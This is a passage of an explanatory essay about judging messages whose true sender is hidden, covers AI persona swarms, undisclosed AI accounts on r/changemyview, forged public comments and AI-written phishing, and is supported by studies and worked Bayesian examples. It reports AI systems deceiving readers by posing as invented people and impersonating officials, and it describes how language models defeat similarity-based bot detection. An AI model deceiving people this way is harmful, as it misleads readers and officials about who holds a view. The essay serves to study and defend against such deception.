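| Consultant is biased towards A | B | 77% | 82% |
| Consultant may be biased towards A | A | 52% | 66% |
| Consultant may be biased towards A | B | 72% | 66% |

Clients were too suspicious of recommendations for A in both versions. Some of this may be ordinary caution, since the third option carried no risk. But when the bias was uncertain, clients also trusted recommendations for B slightly too much. Unbiased consultants had noticed that recommending A made them look biased, and they falsely recommended B in 51% of cases where A was better. The equivalent on the bus-lane forum would be a sincere supporter criticising the lanes to avoid looking like a lobbyist.

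Clients seem to have missed this second kind of dishonesty, though Chung and Harbaugh caution that they had only four independent sessions and that the evidence on B is not conclusive. The evidence is firmer that biased consultants lied more when clients were unsure of their bias (56% compared with 41%), although practice in the earlier version may explain some of the increase.

Clients discounted the advice poorly, but they still did much better than if they had ignored it. Over the whole experiment, they earned about $27, compared with $20 if they had always taken the third option and $30 if they had responded perfectly.

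### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Other experiments have found the opposite mistake, too little discounting of a known bias. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises one in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. The estimators earned less than when the conflict stayed secret. A second experiment, with house prices, had the same result.

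Loewenstein and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing: some try to offset the discount they expect, and others feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. The estimators tend to start from the figure they hear and adjust it too little, perhaps because they don't know how much such an adviser would exaggerate.

This may explain much of the contrast with Chung and Harbaugh's clients, who saw a simple choice between two recommendations and played ten rounds of each version. An estimator who hears "$25" has to guess how much the figure is exaggerated. Similarly, a reader of a lobbyist's comment may know his employer but not which facts he left out.

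Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow bad advice. In another of these experiments, participants chose between two lotteries, one of which was clearly better. Some advisers gained only if the participant chose the worse one. Among participants whose adviser recommended the worse lottery, 52% took it when the conflict of interest was secret and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made them trust the advice less, but they felt awkward about refusing because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. The effect was much weaker when a third party quietly told them about the conflict, and people also resisted the advice better when they could decide in private.

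A forum reader usually decides in private and has no obligation to the writer, so this pressure should matter little to her. It should also have been weak in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where the survey page revealed the chatbot's aim. Their chatbot couldn't exaggerate in response to the disclosure, because it had no information about which card a participant had seen. A campaign that knows its messages will carry such a notice could adjust them to compensate, as the coin-jar advisers did with their advice. The halving of persuasion may therefore overstate what disclosure would achieve.

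Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of advice from an adviser with a conflict of interest almost at face value, but gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without one. They discounted it only if both advisers' interests were clear, the conflicted advice was obviously slanted, and the two pieces of advice arrived together. Readers of anonymous comments don't know the commenters' interests, even when many people have replied to the same post.

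### Learning the source too late

In all the disclosure experiments described so far, people learned the source before or along with the message. A reader of a covert campaign learns it afterwards, if at all. For a Bayesian, the order makes no difference. If a comment she took for her neighbour's moved her from 50% to 80% on the bus lanes, learning that the lobbyist wrote it should bring her down to 55%, where she would have been if she had known from the start.

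During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues found that an army film had a larger effect on American soldiers' opinions nine weeks after they watched it than five days after. Psychologists call such a delayed increase a *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people remember a message longer than they remember their reason to distrust it.

Suppose a comment's arguments would move a reader by 10 points, but she learns that a lobbyist wrote it and discounts it by 8, so it moves her by only 2. A month later, the arguments have lost half their force and she has forgotten the lobbyist. The comment now moves her by 5 points, more than it did on the first day. If the discount had faded only as fast as the arguments, the effect would have dropped to 1 point.

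*Sleeper effect*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that later studies did not find the effect as a general result for sources with low credibility. In 16 experiments and a replication, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues produced it reliably when people noted the important arguments, learned the reason for distrust after the message, and then immediately rated the communicator's trustworthiness.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available experiments and found that persuasion increased over time when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for distrust after reading it. A weak comment from a dubious account is therefore unlikely to become more persuasive over time, while a well-argued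 one is more likely to if readers learn afterward that it came from a campaign.

A sleeper effect also requires the arguments to keep persuading over time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI conversations moved attitudes by 12.9 points at first, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. If the bus-lane comment also kept about a seventh of its force, its effect would be 1.4 points even after the reader had completely forgotten the lobbyist. That is less than its 2-point effect on the first day, so there would be no sleeper effect. Some other AI conversations have had effects that lasted for weeks, which makes a sleeper effect more plausible.

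Even without a delayed rise, discounting a message late may have little effect. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 people read an invented news report in which a reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for killing fish in a river by dumping toxic waste. Another reporter then said there was no evidence against the company. Each reporter was either a reliable journalist or a blogger with a record of misleading stories. Half the readers learned which kind each reporter was just before reading that reporter's statement. The others learned it only after reading the statement and answering questions about what they thought had happened.

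About 45 minutes later, the readers who had known in advance who was speaking gave more weight to the journalist than to the blogger. The reporters' credibility made no difference to the judgment of those who had learned afterwards. Hey and colleagues' explanation is that people build an understanding of the event as they read and don't revise it when they find out who was speaking.

Some of the late group may have forgotten the descriptions. They saw the descriptions again when they later rated the reporters, so these ratings don't show what they remembered while judging the company. They also weren't told that the source had deceived them, and knowing this might have made them think again. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises a related problem with warnings on false news. A reader who later sees the same story on another site, without its warning, may no longer connect the warning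 with the story.

Users of r/changemyview learned about the AI accounts on 26 April 2025, between one and five months after reading the comments. A poster who had awarded a delta could look up the exchange and reconsider. Somebody who had only read the thread would have to remember the comment, recognise the account, and work out how much it had influenced her. Learning which claims were false may help her more than learning who sent them. In Hey and colleagues' experiment, readers agreed less with the accusation against the company after reading that there was no evidence for it, though people usually still partly believe a claim after such a correction. Someone who had read the surrogacy story would probably have gained more from hearing that the woman did not exist than that the account belonged to a university.

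## What changes when one sender speaks through many accounts?

The University of Zurich researchers had 34 accounts on r/changemyview, but their system picked a single reply to each post. They could instead have used ten accounts to make the same point in one thread, and the poster would probably have taken them for ten people who agreed.

Agreement between strangers is good evidence if they reached their views independently. Suppose each resident who comments on the bus lanes praises them with probability 0.6 if the lanes work and 0.3 if they don't, so that one favourable comment has a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten independent favourable comments multiply the odds that the lanes work by 2^10, or 1,024, which raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 99.9%. If one resident wrote all ten from different accounts, the comments contain only what that resident knows, so together they should only double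 the odds, raising confidence to 67%. If the writer was a lobbyist who would have praised the lanes whether or not they worked, the reader's confidence should stay at 50%.

A reader who can't see that comments share a source gives them too much weight, but even a slight suspicion greatly reduces the error. Say she thinks there is a 1% chance that one resident is behind all ten comments. The probability of ten favourable comments is then 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.0120 if the lanes work, and 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.0030 if they don't. The ratio is 4, instead of the 1,024 she would get if she were certain the comments were independent. Unanimity is evidence of a common source because ten independent residents would all praise the lanes only about six times in a thousand even if the lanes worked, whereas one person's ten accounts would all express the same view.

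An operator can get around this by faking some disagreement. Suppose eight comments praise the lanes and two criticise them. A reader who was sure the writers were independent should multiply her odds by about 84. If she instead sees a 1% chance that a single sender wrote them all and always uses this mix, she should still multiply her odds by 28, seven times as much as for unanimous praise. Knapp's fake reviewers temper their praise for a similar reason.

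Real people's judgments aren't fully independent either, since ten neighbours may have read the same leaflet. If *n* people make equally good guesses and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent guesses. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred people's guesses are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more people can never raise that number above ten.

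Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry about this loss of independence in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), which later appeared in *Science*. They also argue that people adjust their opinions to their peers' opinions more than to evidence, so many fake accounts could sway them by looking like a majority. They cite no experiment for that comparison. If they are right, though, working out the correct likelihood ratio only partly protects a reader, because she may still go along with the apparent majority just to avoid standing out.

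### From copied posts to AI personas

A *bot account* is an online account that appears to belong to a person but is run wholly or mostly by software. Older bots did simple things in bulk. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) recounts how bots inflated politicians' follower counts and flooded news streams to disrupt dissidents during the Arab uprisings of 2011. The paper also compares bots with people on Twitter. It finds that bots relied on features that are easy to automate, such as hashtags and positive words, while people did more things that require following a conversation, such as replying in threads.

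Accounts run by one sender could be detected because they resembled each other. Detection software flags accounts whose activity is too similar to have arisen independently, such as accounts that post the same text at the same moment. A reader who suspects that ten favourable comments came from one person is making the same inference with far less data.

Language models remove much of the similarity between accounts run by one sender. One model can make the same argument in the voices of a retired bus driver, a shopkeeper and a student, in different words and at different hours. It can also answer replies, which a fixed script could not do convincingly. In Yan and colleagues' chat experiment, people who spent ten minutes with AI agents could barely tell them from human teammates.

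Schroeder and colleagues call a set of AI agents that do this together a *swarm*. Each agent keeps an identity and a memory, so an agent posing as a retired driver doesn't contradict in March what it wrote in January. The agents share an objective but vary their tone and content, adapt to the responses they get, and need little human oversight. They may also work across several platforms. A central program could update their shared story, test many versions of a message, and spread the ones that get the most engagement. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst compare a swarm to a "coordinated social organism" and earlier botnets to a megaphone.

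People often use "swarm" for much simpler systems, so *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from automated botnets, which don't adapt, and from networks of AI-written personas that human operators still largely direct. It puts agents that revise their own intermediate goals in a further category. A person directing ten AI personas can make a reader of the bus-lane forum overcount the senders as badly as a swarm can, so the distinction hardly matters to her. It does affect scale, because one person can direct only so many personas.

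### Reasons to doubt the scale of the threat

Most of what Schroeder and colleagues describe is a projection, and they say the harms depend on how platforms and governments behave. Their paper also gives a good reason for doubt. In 2016, Russia's state-backed Internet Research Agency used human operators to try to influence Americans on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures would miss, and that AI can overcome the cost and slowness of human operators.

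AI makes it easy to write messages for many accounts, but that doesn't guarantee them an audience. A thousand persuasive personas persuade nobody if they have no followers, and a few accounts get most of the attention on a national platform. Schroeder and colleagues predict that agents will get around this by mapping social networks and joining the communities where they would have the most influence. Even messages that reach people may have little effect, as Kalla found with a chatbot that argued quietly for eight weeks.

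These doubts apply less where few people write. Anyone who opens a thread about bus lanes in one town will see most of the comments in it, so ten accounts are enough to make a view look like the town's opinion. The same is true of an official's inbox.

### How common are bot accounts?

To allow for false agreement, readers need a rough idea of how common it is, but the published figures aren't directly comparable because some are counts of accounts and others are counts of posts.

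Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts both malicious accounts and personal profiles made for a business or a pet as fake, so not all fake accounts are bots. Meta took action against 1.1 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter alone, but it catches many such accounts within minutes of their creation, so the number of removals is a poor guide to how many fake accounts users encounter.

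Figures for Twitter, now X, are much higher. Ng and Carley applied a classifier called BotHunter to about 200 million users who had posted about seven events, including elections, the coronavirus and two superhero films. It labelled about 20% of them bots on average, and 43% in the discussion of the 2020 US election. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* classifies nearly half of the accounts in a sample of climate activism (44,121 of 93,499) as bots. These figures cover only accounts that discussed particular subjects, which may attract bots, and they include harmless bots, such as one that posted coronavirus statistics. The figures are also old, and this kind of research became much harder after Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023.

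The numbers depend heavily on the software's mistakes. If a detector flags a share *h* of bots and a share *f* of people, and flags a share *q* of all accounts, the true share of bots is

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*)

If a bot detector catches 80% of bots and flags 20% of all accounts, the true share of bots depends on how often it wrongly flags people. The true share is about 14% if it wrongly flags 10% of people, and about 8% if it wrongly flags 15%. Researchers seldom know these rates for the accounts they are studying, and *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, cites evidence that detectors lose much of their accuracy on datasets other than their own.

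Botometer, a widely used bot detector from Indiana University, examines roughly a thousand features of a Twitter account and returns a score between 0 and 1, but it has no official cutoff for calling an account a bot. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who spread false news, notes that researchers have used cutoffs from 0.25 to 0.76. In that study, 272 accounts scored above 0.4, but only 11 of them looked like bots when checked by hand. The software may mistake very active people for bots, although a person checking profiles could also miss a well-made bot.

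Users' suspicions that an account is a bot are somewhat informative when enough users share them. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed more than a million checks that the public ran on Botometer between 2020 and 2023. People mostly checked established, busy accounts, with a median age of 1,418 days compared with 728 for Twitter accounts in general. Accounts that many people suspected had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. But users checked 85% of the accounts only once, and nobody else could see their checks.

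On Reddit, most of the bots that people have identified are useful. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, collected 3,389 accounts that users had recognised as bots and rated at least ten times. Many of these bots moderate forums or provide information, and the number of active ones has fallen since early 2022. We can learn little about hidden campaigns from this sample because it excludes covert bots that nobody recognised. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount covert bots.

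### How common are AI-written posts?

The most detailed recent figures come from Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software. Between April and June 2026 its browser extension scanned about a million posts that its users scrolled past, leaving out any under 50 words. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share that the software judged to be fully AI-generated:

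| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The sample includes only users who agreed to share their data. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*) that the figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install a detector tend to avoid AI writing. But these users may also work in technology and follow people who use AI a lot, which would make the figures too high. Spero puts the false-alarm rate at about one in 10,000. If that is right, nearly all the flagged posts are AI-written, and the software's main error is missing AI text.

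A reader would look for agreement in the replies, and on Reddit 98% of those were written by humans. When AI replies are that rare, even an excellent reader's verdict of "AI" is unreliable. Russell's experts, who identified AI articles almost perfectly, were 28 times as likely to call an article AI when it was AI-written as when it was human-written. If they did equally well on short replies, which is optimistic, a verdict of "AI" would be right 36% of the time on Reddit, compared with 95% for a long LinkedIn post.

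An earlier study also found little AI text in arguments on Reddit. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran the detector Fast-DetectGPT on comments in 51 forums from 2022 to 2024. The highest monthly share of AI text was 8.5% of tested comments, in r/teenagers in February 2023. In the discussion forums, which included r/changemyview and r/politics, the monthly share never passed 1.3%. But they counted only comments that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written, and they left out short comments, which removed about three quarters of the total.

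Their detector may also have missed much of the machine-written text it tested. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used the same software on somewhat shorter texts and found that posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 scored almost the same as those from 2021 and 2022. But the software did not reliably catch machine-written comments when the researchers tested it on text from four language models, so the similar scores don't establish that machine-written text had not increased.

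Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written also depend on what counts as AI-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, after correcting for detector errors, that nearly 25% of web pages contained some AI-generated text by August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a Pew Research Center study of 10,000 pages from July found "significant signs" of AI authorship in 10%. A page with one AI-written paragraph may well count towards the first figure but not the second.

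None of these estimates measures how often several comments have the same hidden sender, which is what the reader of the bus-lane forum needs to know. LinkedIn has the most AI text on Pangram's list, but people there mostly post under their own names and may each be speaking for themselves. A campaign that produces a tiny part of the text on Reddit could still write most of one thread.

### What recent influence operations have achieved

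Meta removed a covert operation in Poland and Belarus in the second half of 2025. It was the only network aimed at the European Economic Area that Meta took down in that period for *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, its term for groups of accounts that deceive people about who is behind them. Meta says it acted before the operation could build a real audience. If so, the operation could have persuaded very few people, although Meta is judging its own work.

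Russian and Chinese operations still seem to rely mainly on repetition. The contractor Two Six Technologies studied inauthentic accounts linked to both countries and found that only 10% of their posts in 2026 contained original content. The share was 72% among a set of outlying accounts, which suggests that some operators have begun to write more for each account. The pro-Russian accounts attacked the United States and President Trump more than they had attacked the country under President Biden. These findings describe what the accounts posted and don't show whether the posts changed any American's mind.

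A third operation seems to bypass human readers. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and get few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues think it is meant for the programs that collect training text for language models, so that a chatbot might later repeat its claims. The chatbot's users would then get those claims from a source they had no reason to connect with Russia. The copying may indicate what the operators intend, but it doesn't show how often chatbots have repeated the claims or what effect this has had.

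Operators can also fake agreement without writing anything. Each day Reddit catches about 25,000 spam posts and comments and revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Votes move a comment up the page and show readers how popular it is. These figures count only what Reddit caught, so they don't measure how many fake votes remain or whether those votes persuade anyone.

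The r/changemyview experiment is still the best measurement of how undisclosed AI messages affected a real online audience. It counted deltas, which the forum's users award to replies that change their view. It tested only single replies, so it doesn't show how much ten agreeing accounts would have added to the effect.

### Officials who count letters

Officials who read public comments often use the number of letters to judge how many people care about an issue. A sender who can produce letters in bulk can therefore make concern look widespread without offering a good argument.

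In 2020, the political scientists Kreps and Kriner tested whether AI-written letters could fool state legislators. They had students write letters for and against positions on six issues, including gun control, taxes and health care. They gave these letters as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, and had it write more. They sent both kinds to legislators and compared how often each got a reply. As they report for Brookings, the response rates differed by just 2% overall, and on three of the six issues there was no difference.

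A reply is only a rough sign of influence, because a legislator's office may answer every letter politely and ignore them all when the vote comes. The experiment suggests that staff could not, or did not try to, screen out machine-written letters, even those written by a model that is now very old. It didn't test what happens when thousands of such letters arrive on the same subject.

Suppose an agency proposes a rule. The probability of a flood of hostile comments is 0.5 if the public hates the rule and 0.01 if the public doesn't mind it. A flood then has a likelihood ratio of 50, and the agency should take it seriously. Now suppose an industry can pay for a flood whatever the public thinks, which raises the second probability to 0.25 and leaves the first unchanged. The ratio falls to 2. The officials receive the same 20,000 letters, but these are now much weaker evidence of public opposition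 because they have become easier to produce.

Identical wording has long helped staff recognise form letters as one campaign. A language model can word every letter differently, so staff who group letters by their text will mistake one campaign for thousands of people writing independently. Some of the signatories may still be real people who agree with the letter. Their support matters, but it is weaker evidence of strong feeling than if each had written their own letter.

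The air-quality agency for greater Los Angeles faced this problem in 2025, when it received 20,000 comments through CiviClick, though whether AI wrote them is disputed. According to Canary Media, most items on the agency's agenda get fewer than ten comments, and the board rejected the proposed rules by 7 votes to 5, so one switched vote would have produced a tie. The Los Angeles Times judged that the comments had almost certainly influenced the board. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how the members would have voted without them.

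Even if every comment had been genuine, the people who signed them would have been only about one in 850 of the 17 million people the agency serves, so the comments could not have shown what most residents wanted. They could have shown that an unusual number of residents felt strongly, but only if those people had chosen to write.

The senders left some traces in the language and metadata of the emails, which made the agency's staff suspicious. Planning Magazine reports that staff contacted about 175 people and that five answered, three of whom denied having written. Even if those five were typical of the rest, the 95% interval for the share of false comments runs from about 15% to 95%.

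In March 2026, state lawmakers asked prosecutors to investigate. Senator Ben Allen said that Californians deserved to know who was behind the comments and "whose interests they were serving" (CleanTechnica, 2026). If one company had paid for all 20,000 comments, the board could have treated their arguments as that company's case and separately tried to find out how many residents agreed.

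## What changes when the sender poses as someone else?

An official who reads an unsigned letter knows that anyone could have written it, so she can trust it only as much as she would trust an average unknown writer. If the letter carries a false signature, as some of those sent to the Los Angeles air-quality agency may have, she trusts it as if the person named had written it, and has no reason to doubt that they did.

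### What forgery does to a trusted name

Suppose readers of the bus-lane forum trust the town's traffic engineer. If the lanes work, there is a 0.9 probability that a message from her about them will say so. If they don't, the probability is 0.05, because she occasionally gets things wrong. The likelihood ratio is 18, which takes a reader from even odds to 95% confidence. A forger writes under her name that the lanes work whether or not they do. If a share *f* of the messages under her name are forgeries, the ratio falls to

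[0.9(1 − *f*) + *f*] / [0.05(1 − *f*) + *f*]

The table shows what this does to a reader who knows *f* and sees one message saying that the lanes work.

| Forgeries among messages under her name | Reader's confidence that the lanes work | Chance that this message is a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0% |
| 1% | 94% | 2% |
| 10% | 86% | 19% |
| 50% | 64% | 68% |

The last column is higher than the first because forgers always praise the lanes, while the engineer praises them only when she thinks they work.

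As long as 99% of messages are authentic, a reader can trust the sender's name and lose almost no accuracy. But forgeries may become more common without her noticing. If half the messages are forged and she still assumes 1% are, a favourable message leaves her 94% confident when she should be 64% confident. A forged message is not evidence, so she should stay at 50% after reading one, and her confidence ends up 44 points too high. On the anonymous forum where one writer in ten was a lobbyist, a lobbyist's comment raised her confidence by only 20 points too much.

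Once readers realise that some messages are forged, the engineer loses credibility too. If half the messages under her name are forgeries, her honest praise raises readers' confidence only to 64%. Becoming more reliable would hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 1/*f*, and even an engineer who never made a mistake could raise their confidence only to 67%. Her criticism of the lanes stays credible because the forger never criticises them, just as bad reviews remain believable in Knapp's model. That criticism would lose credibility as well if an opponent of the lanes started forging her messages.

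Readers can sometimes recognise a forgery from its content. Fiebelkorn (2026), in *City Councilor Tammy Fiebelkorn Statement on Falsely Attributed Comments*, complained that someone had used her name that morning to support emissions permits for Project Jupiter, a planned data centre in New Mexico that she opposes. If a reader expects 1% of messages under her name to be forged, and sees a 1% chance that the real councillor would support the permits, the comment is about as likely to be forged as genuine. But this works only for readers who know her views, and state agency staff can't know the views of everyone who writes in.

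### A person, an institution or a kind of person

When a sender poses as a real person, that person can at least deny having sent the message. In mid-June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal and used AI to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to a cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. Fortune (2025) reported that the cable, dated 3 July, went to all embassies and consulates. The warning could go out within weeks because Rubio was a real person whose department knew what he had sent.

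Knowing the person being impersonated doesn't always protect the recipient. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes text messages and AI-generated voice messages dating back to 2023. Their targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances, who might seem best placed to recognise a fake.

An institution has no single voice that a recipient could recognise, and someone who has never spoken to its staff cannot tell that an impostor sounds wrong. Between December 2023 and February 2025, the FBI (2025) received more than 100 reports of fraudsters posing as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Most claimed to have recovered the victim's lost money or offered to help do so. But an institution can announce what it never does. The US Justice Department states that its Criminal Division will not ask the public for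 money by text message or through apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, so a recipient can reject any such request without judging how well it is written.

When a sender poses as a kind of person, such as a patient, a veteran or a local resident, there is usually no specific person who can deny having written the message. The account that wrote "as a Black man" on r/changemyview did not use any particular man's name, so no victim could come forward. Readers therefore seldom learn about such forgeries and have little basis for estimating *f*. If they do learn, they may trust every real member of the group less. In Planning Magazine, Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, similarly argues that more AI comments in public consultations will make all comments less credible.

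Some impostors both invent people and impersonate real ones. A company called Research Gold advertised medical research by human specialists. *Company Offering '100% Human-Written, Never AI' Medical Research Is Entirely AI* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that these specialists were either AI-generated or real people whose identities the company had used without permission. Only the real people could object to being presented this way.

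### Disputed names in New Mexico

In October 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, reported on his office's analysis of all 17,419 comments on Project Jupiter's air-quality permit. *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) describes problems well beyond the 42 or so comments already reported as possibly fraudulent. One computer had sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, and several of the officials told Torrez they had neither written nor authorised them. About 60% of all the comments were the same form letter supporting the project, most with out-of-state phone numbers. About 4,700 others, mostly against the project, came from 17 internet addresses.

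Torrez concluded that a "substantial share" of the comments did not come from members of the public acting on their own. This is weaker than a claim of forgery. Thousands of real supporters can send the same letter from a campaign's website, and real opponents at a meeting might share a connection. The phone numbers are harder to explain, though people sometimes keep their old numbers when they move. Torrez said that his letter did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment. The evidence Bowling describes concerns names and connections, and none of it shows that AI wrote the text.

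Oracle, one of the companies behind the data centre, had offered a more innocent explanation in July. In its *Project Jupiter Statement* (2026), a vice president said that the disputed comments Oracle had finished reviewing came from real residents who shared a name with someone else, and that others needed more investigation. Shared names could well explain some individual complaints, but they are a poor explanation for comments in the names of 22 officials and organisations coming from one computer.

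Torrez asked the environment department to set aside the comments he had flagged and mark them as unverified. If he flagged both the form letters and the comments from the 17 addresses, they would make up about 85% of all comments. Real residents could have their comments temporarily set aside because someone had misused other people's names.

### How well do AI-written impersonations work?

Most of the experiments use *phishing*, which means posing as a trusted sender to get someone to click a link or give away information. A click shows that the recipient believed the message enough to act on it, which is different from a change of opinion.

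Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran the largest of these experiments during a university's security training, sending one email to each of 7,741 people. Among delivered emails, 10.4% of those an AI had personalised using public information led to a click, compared with 3.7% of generic AI emails and 4.1% of generic emails written by people. (The paper reports 10.0% for the personalised emails because it includes undelivered emails in that group only.) The recipients knew an exercise was coming, which probably lowered all these rates.

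On these figures, the click rate for personalised emails was about 2.6 times that for generic ones, but part of the difference is probably because most of the generic emails seem to have gone to people without a public profile, who clicked less. Among people with a public profile, click rates ranged across subgroups from 3.3% to 7.6% for generic emails and from 6.3% to 12.7% for personalised ones. Personalising made almost no difference for the people with the most public information.

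In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey whose participants knew they were judging phishing messages, the most personalised messages were the most convincing, but wrong or vague details raised suspicion. Messages that mentioned a coworker also did well, but all of them were in the most personalised group, so the survey can't show whether mentioning the coworker made the difference. As messages became more personalised, participants who would not click became less likely to choose reporting them over simply deleting them. If people behave this way at work, their colleagues will hear least about the most convincing impersonations.

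The evidence is mixed on whether AI impersonates as well as people do. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. Emails by human experts and fully automated emails each had a click rate of 54%, compared with 56% for AI with human help and 12% for the control group. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates for AI and the experts could differ by more than 25 points. Czybik and colleagues found a clear human advantage. When people wrote the personalised emails, 24 of the 99 delivered led to a click (24.2%, 95% interval roughly 17% to 34%). But the study used small AI models, and a stronger one might do better.

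### What 25 volunteers can show

In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024; journal version 2026), Francia, Taylor and colleagues at Brigham Young University compared phishing texts written by AI and by people. Volunteers first described their jobs, hobbies and recent social media posts. About a month later, 25 of them each received 12 personalised text messages on paper, six written by GPT-4 and six by students who had practised writing phishing messages in class. They ranked the messages by how likely they would be to click, and marked the point below which they wouldn't.

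The volunteers said they would click on 42 of the 150 AI messages (28%) and 32 of the 150 student messages (21.3%). This difference is too small to show that the AI messages worked better. The odds ratio was 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 2.45, so the student messages may even have worked slightly better. According to the abstract, however, people often find the AI messages more convincing. Detecting a real difference of this size would take about 100 participants, according to email security company Paubox's account of the journal version.

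The study gives better evidence about how a message's subject affects whether people click. Volunteers would have clicked on 38% of the messages about their jobs, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about their posts. One volunteer, a banker, said that a fake alert looked just like the fraud alerts at work. Another thought that an invitation to a gardening club might have come from "somebody from our community". These messages relied on trust in an institution and in neighbours.

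The volunteers were also poor at recognising AI, guessing the source correctly 52% of the time. According to Paubox, 66% of the AI messages contained emojis, compared with 2% of those written by students. Only five volunteers mentioned emojis when explaining their guesses, and three of them took emojis as a sign of a human writer.

None of these experiments separates the effect of using someone else's name from the effect of the writing. To do that, researchers would have to send the same message with and without a trusted name. Ballot and colleagues came closest, in the debates where an AI seemed to reduce belief in vaccine conspiracy theories more when it posed as a person.

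### Why a phone call works better than close reading

The forger chooses everything in a message, including its tone and personal details, so a careful reader may find nothing wrong with it. But the recipient can check with the supposed sender through a *second channel*, one that doesn't come from the message, such as a phone number the recipient already had, where the forger normally doesn't control who answers.

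In the engineer example, suppose forgeries make up 10% of the messages under her name. A favourable message then has a 19% chance of being forged. Suppose also that the forger uses AI, the engineer doesn't, and the reader is as good at recognising AI as the volunteers at Brigham Young. If the reader decides that AI wrote the message, the chance of forgery rises only to 20%. If the engineer also drafts with AI, the reader's verdict is no evidence of forgery. The reader could instead phone the engineer, who remembers correctly 99% of the time whether she sent a message. The chance of forgery rises to 96% if she denies sending it and drops to 0.2% if she confirms it. Once she confirms it, the reader can trust the message almost as much as before anyone forged her name.

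To check who sent a message, the FBI recommends finding the supposed sender's number independently and calling it, since a number given in the message might lead back to the impostor. The bureau also suggests looking for small flaws in images and voices, but concedes that AI-generated content is often hard to identify. Calling should remain useful for longer than looking for flaws, which will probably become less useful as the technology improves.

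A question that only the real person could answer can expose an impersonator. In 2024, a Ferrari executive stopped one by asking about a book the real person had recommended, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. Similarly, the FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word.

These checks can fail if the impostor has taken over a real account. The FBI warned in May 2025 that criminals could use an official's account to target that person's contacts. If a strange request comes from a colleague's real email account and the recipient replies by email to check it, the impostor may be the one who confirms it.

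Confirming who sent a message also takes time. A call is worthwhile before sending a large payment, but few people would make one about a comment on bus lanes. Officials who receive thousands of letters can't phone everyone, and few of the people they contact may reply, as the Los Angeles agency found. Some officials discover forgeries by accident. Canary Media reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them hadn't sent them.

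To make confirmation easier, New Mexico has since August 2026 sent an automatic message to any email address given with a public comment, asking the recipient to confirm or disown the comment. The New Mexico Environment Department's *NMED bolsters public comment protections* (2026) says that the people named on the 42 disputed comments would have received such messages immediately, but this is true only if the comments gave those people's real addresses. A lack of reply is also hard to interpret, since genuine commenters may ignore the message too.

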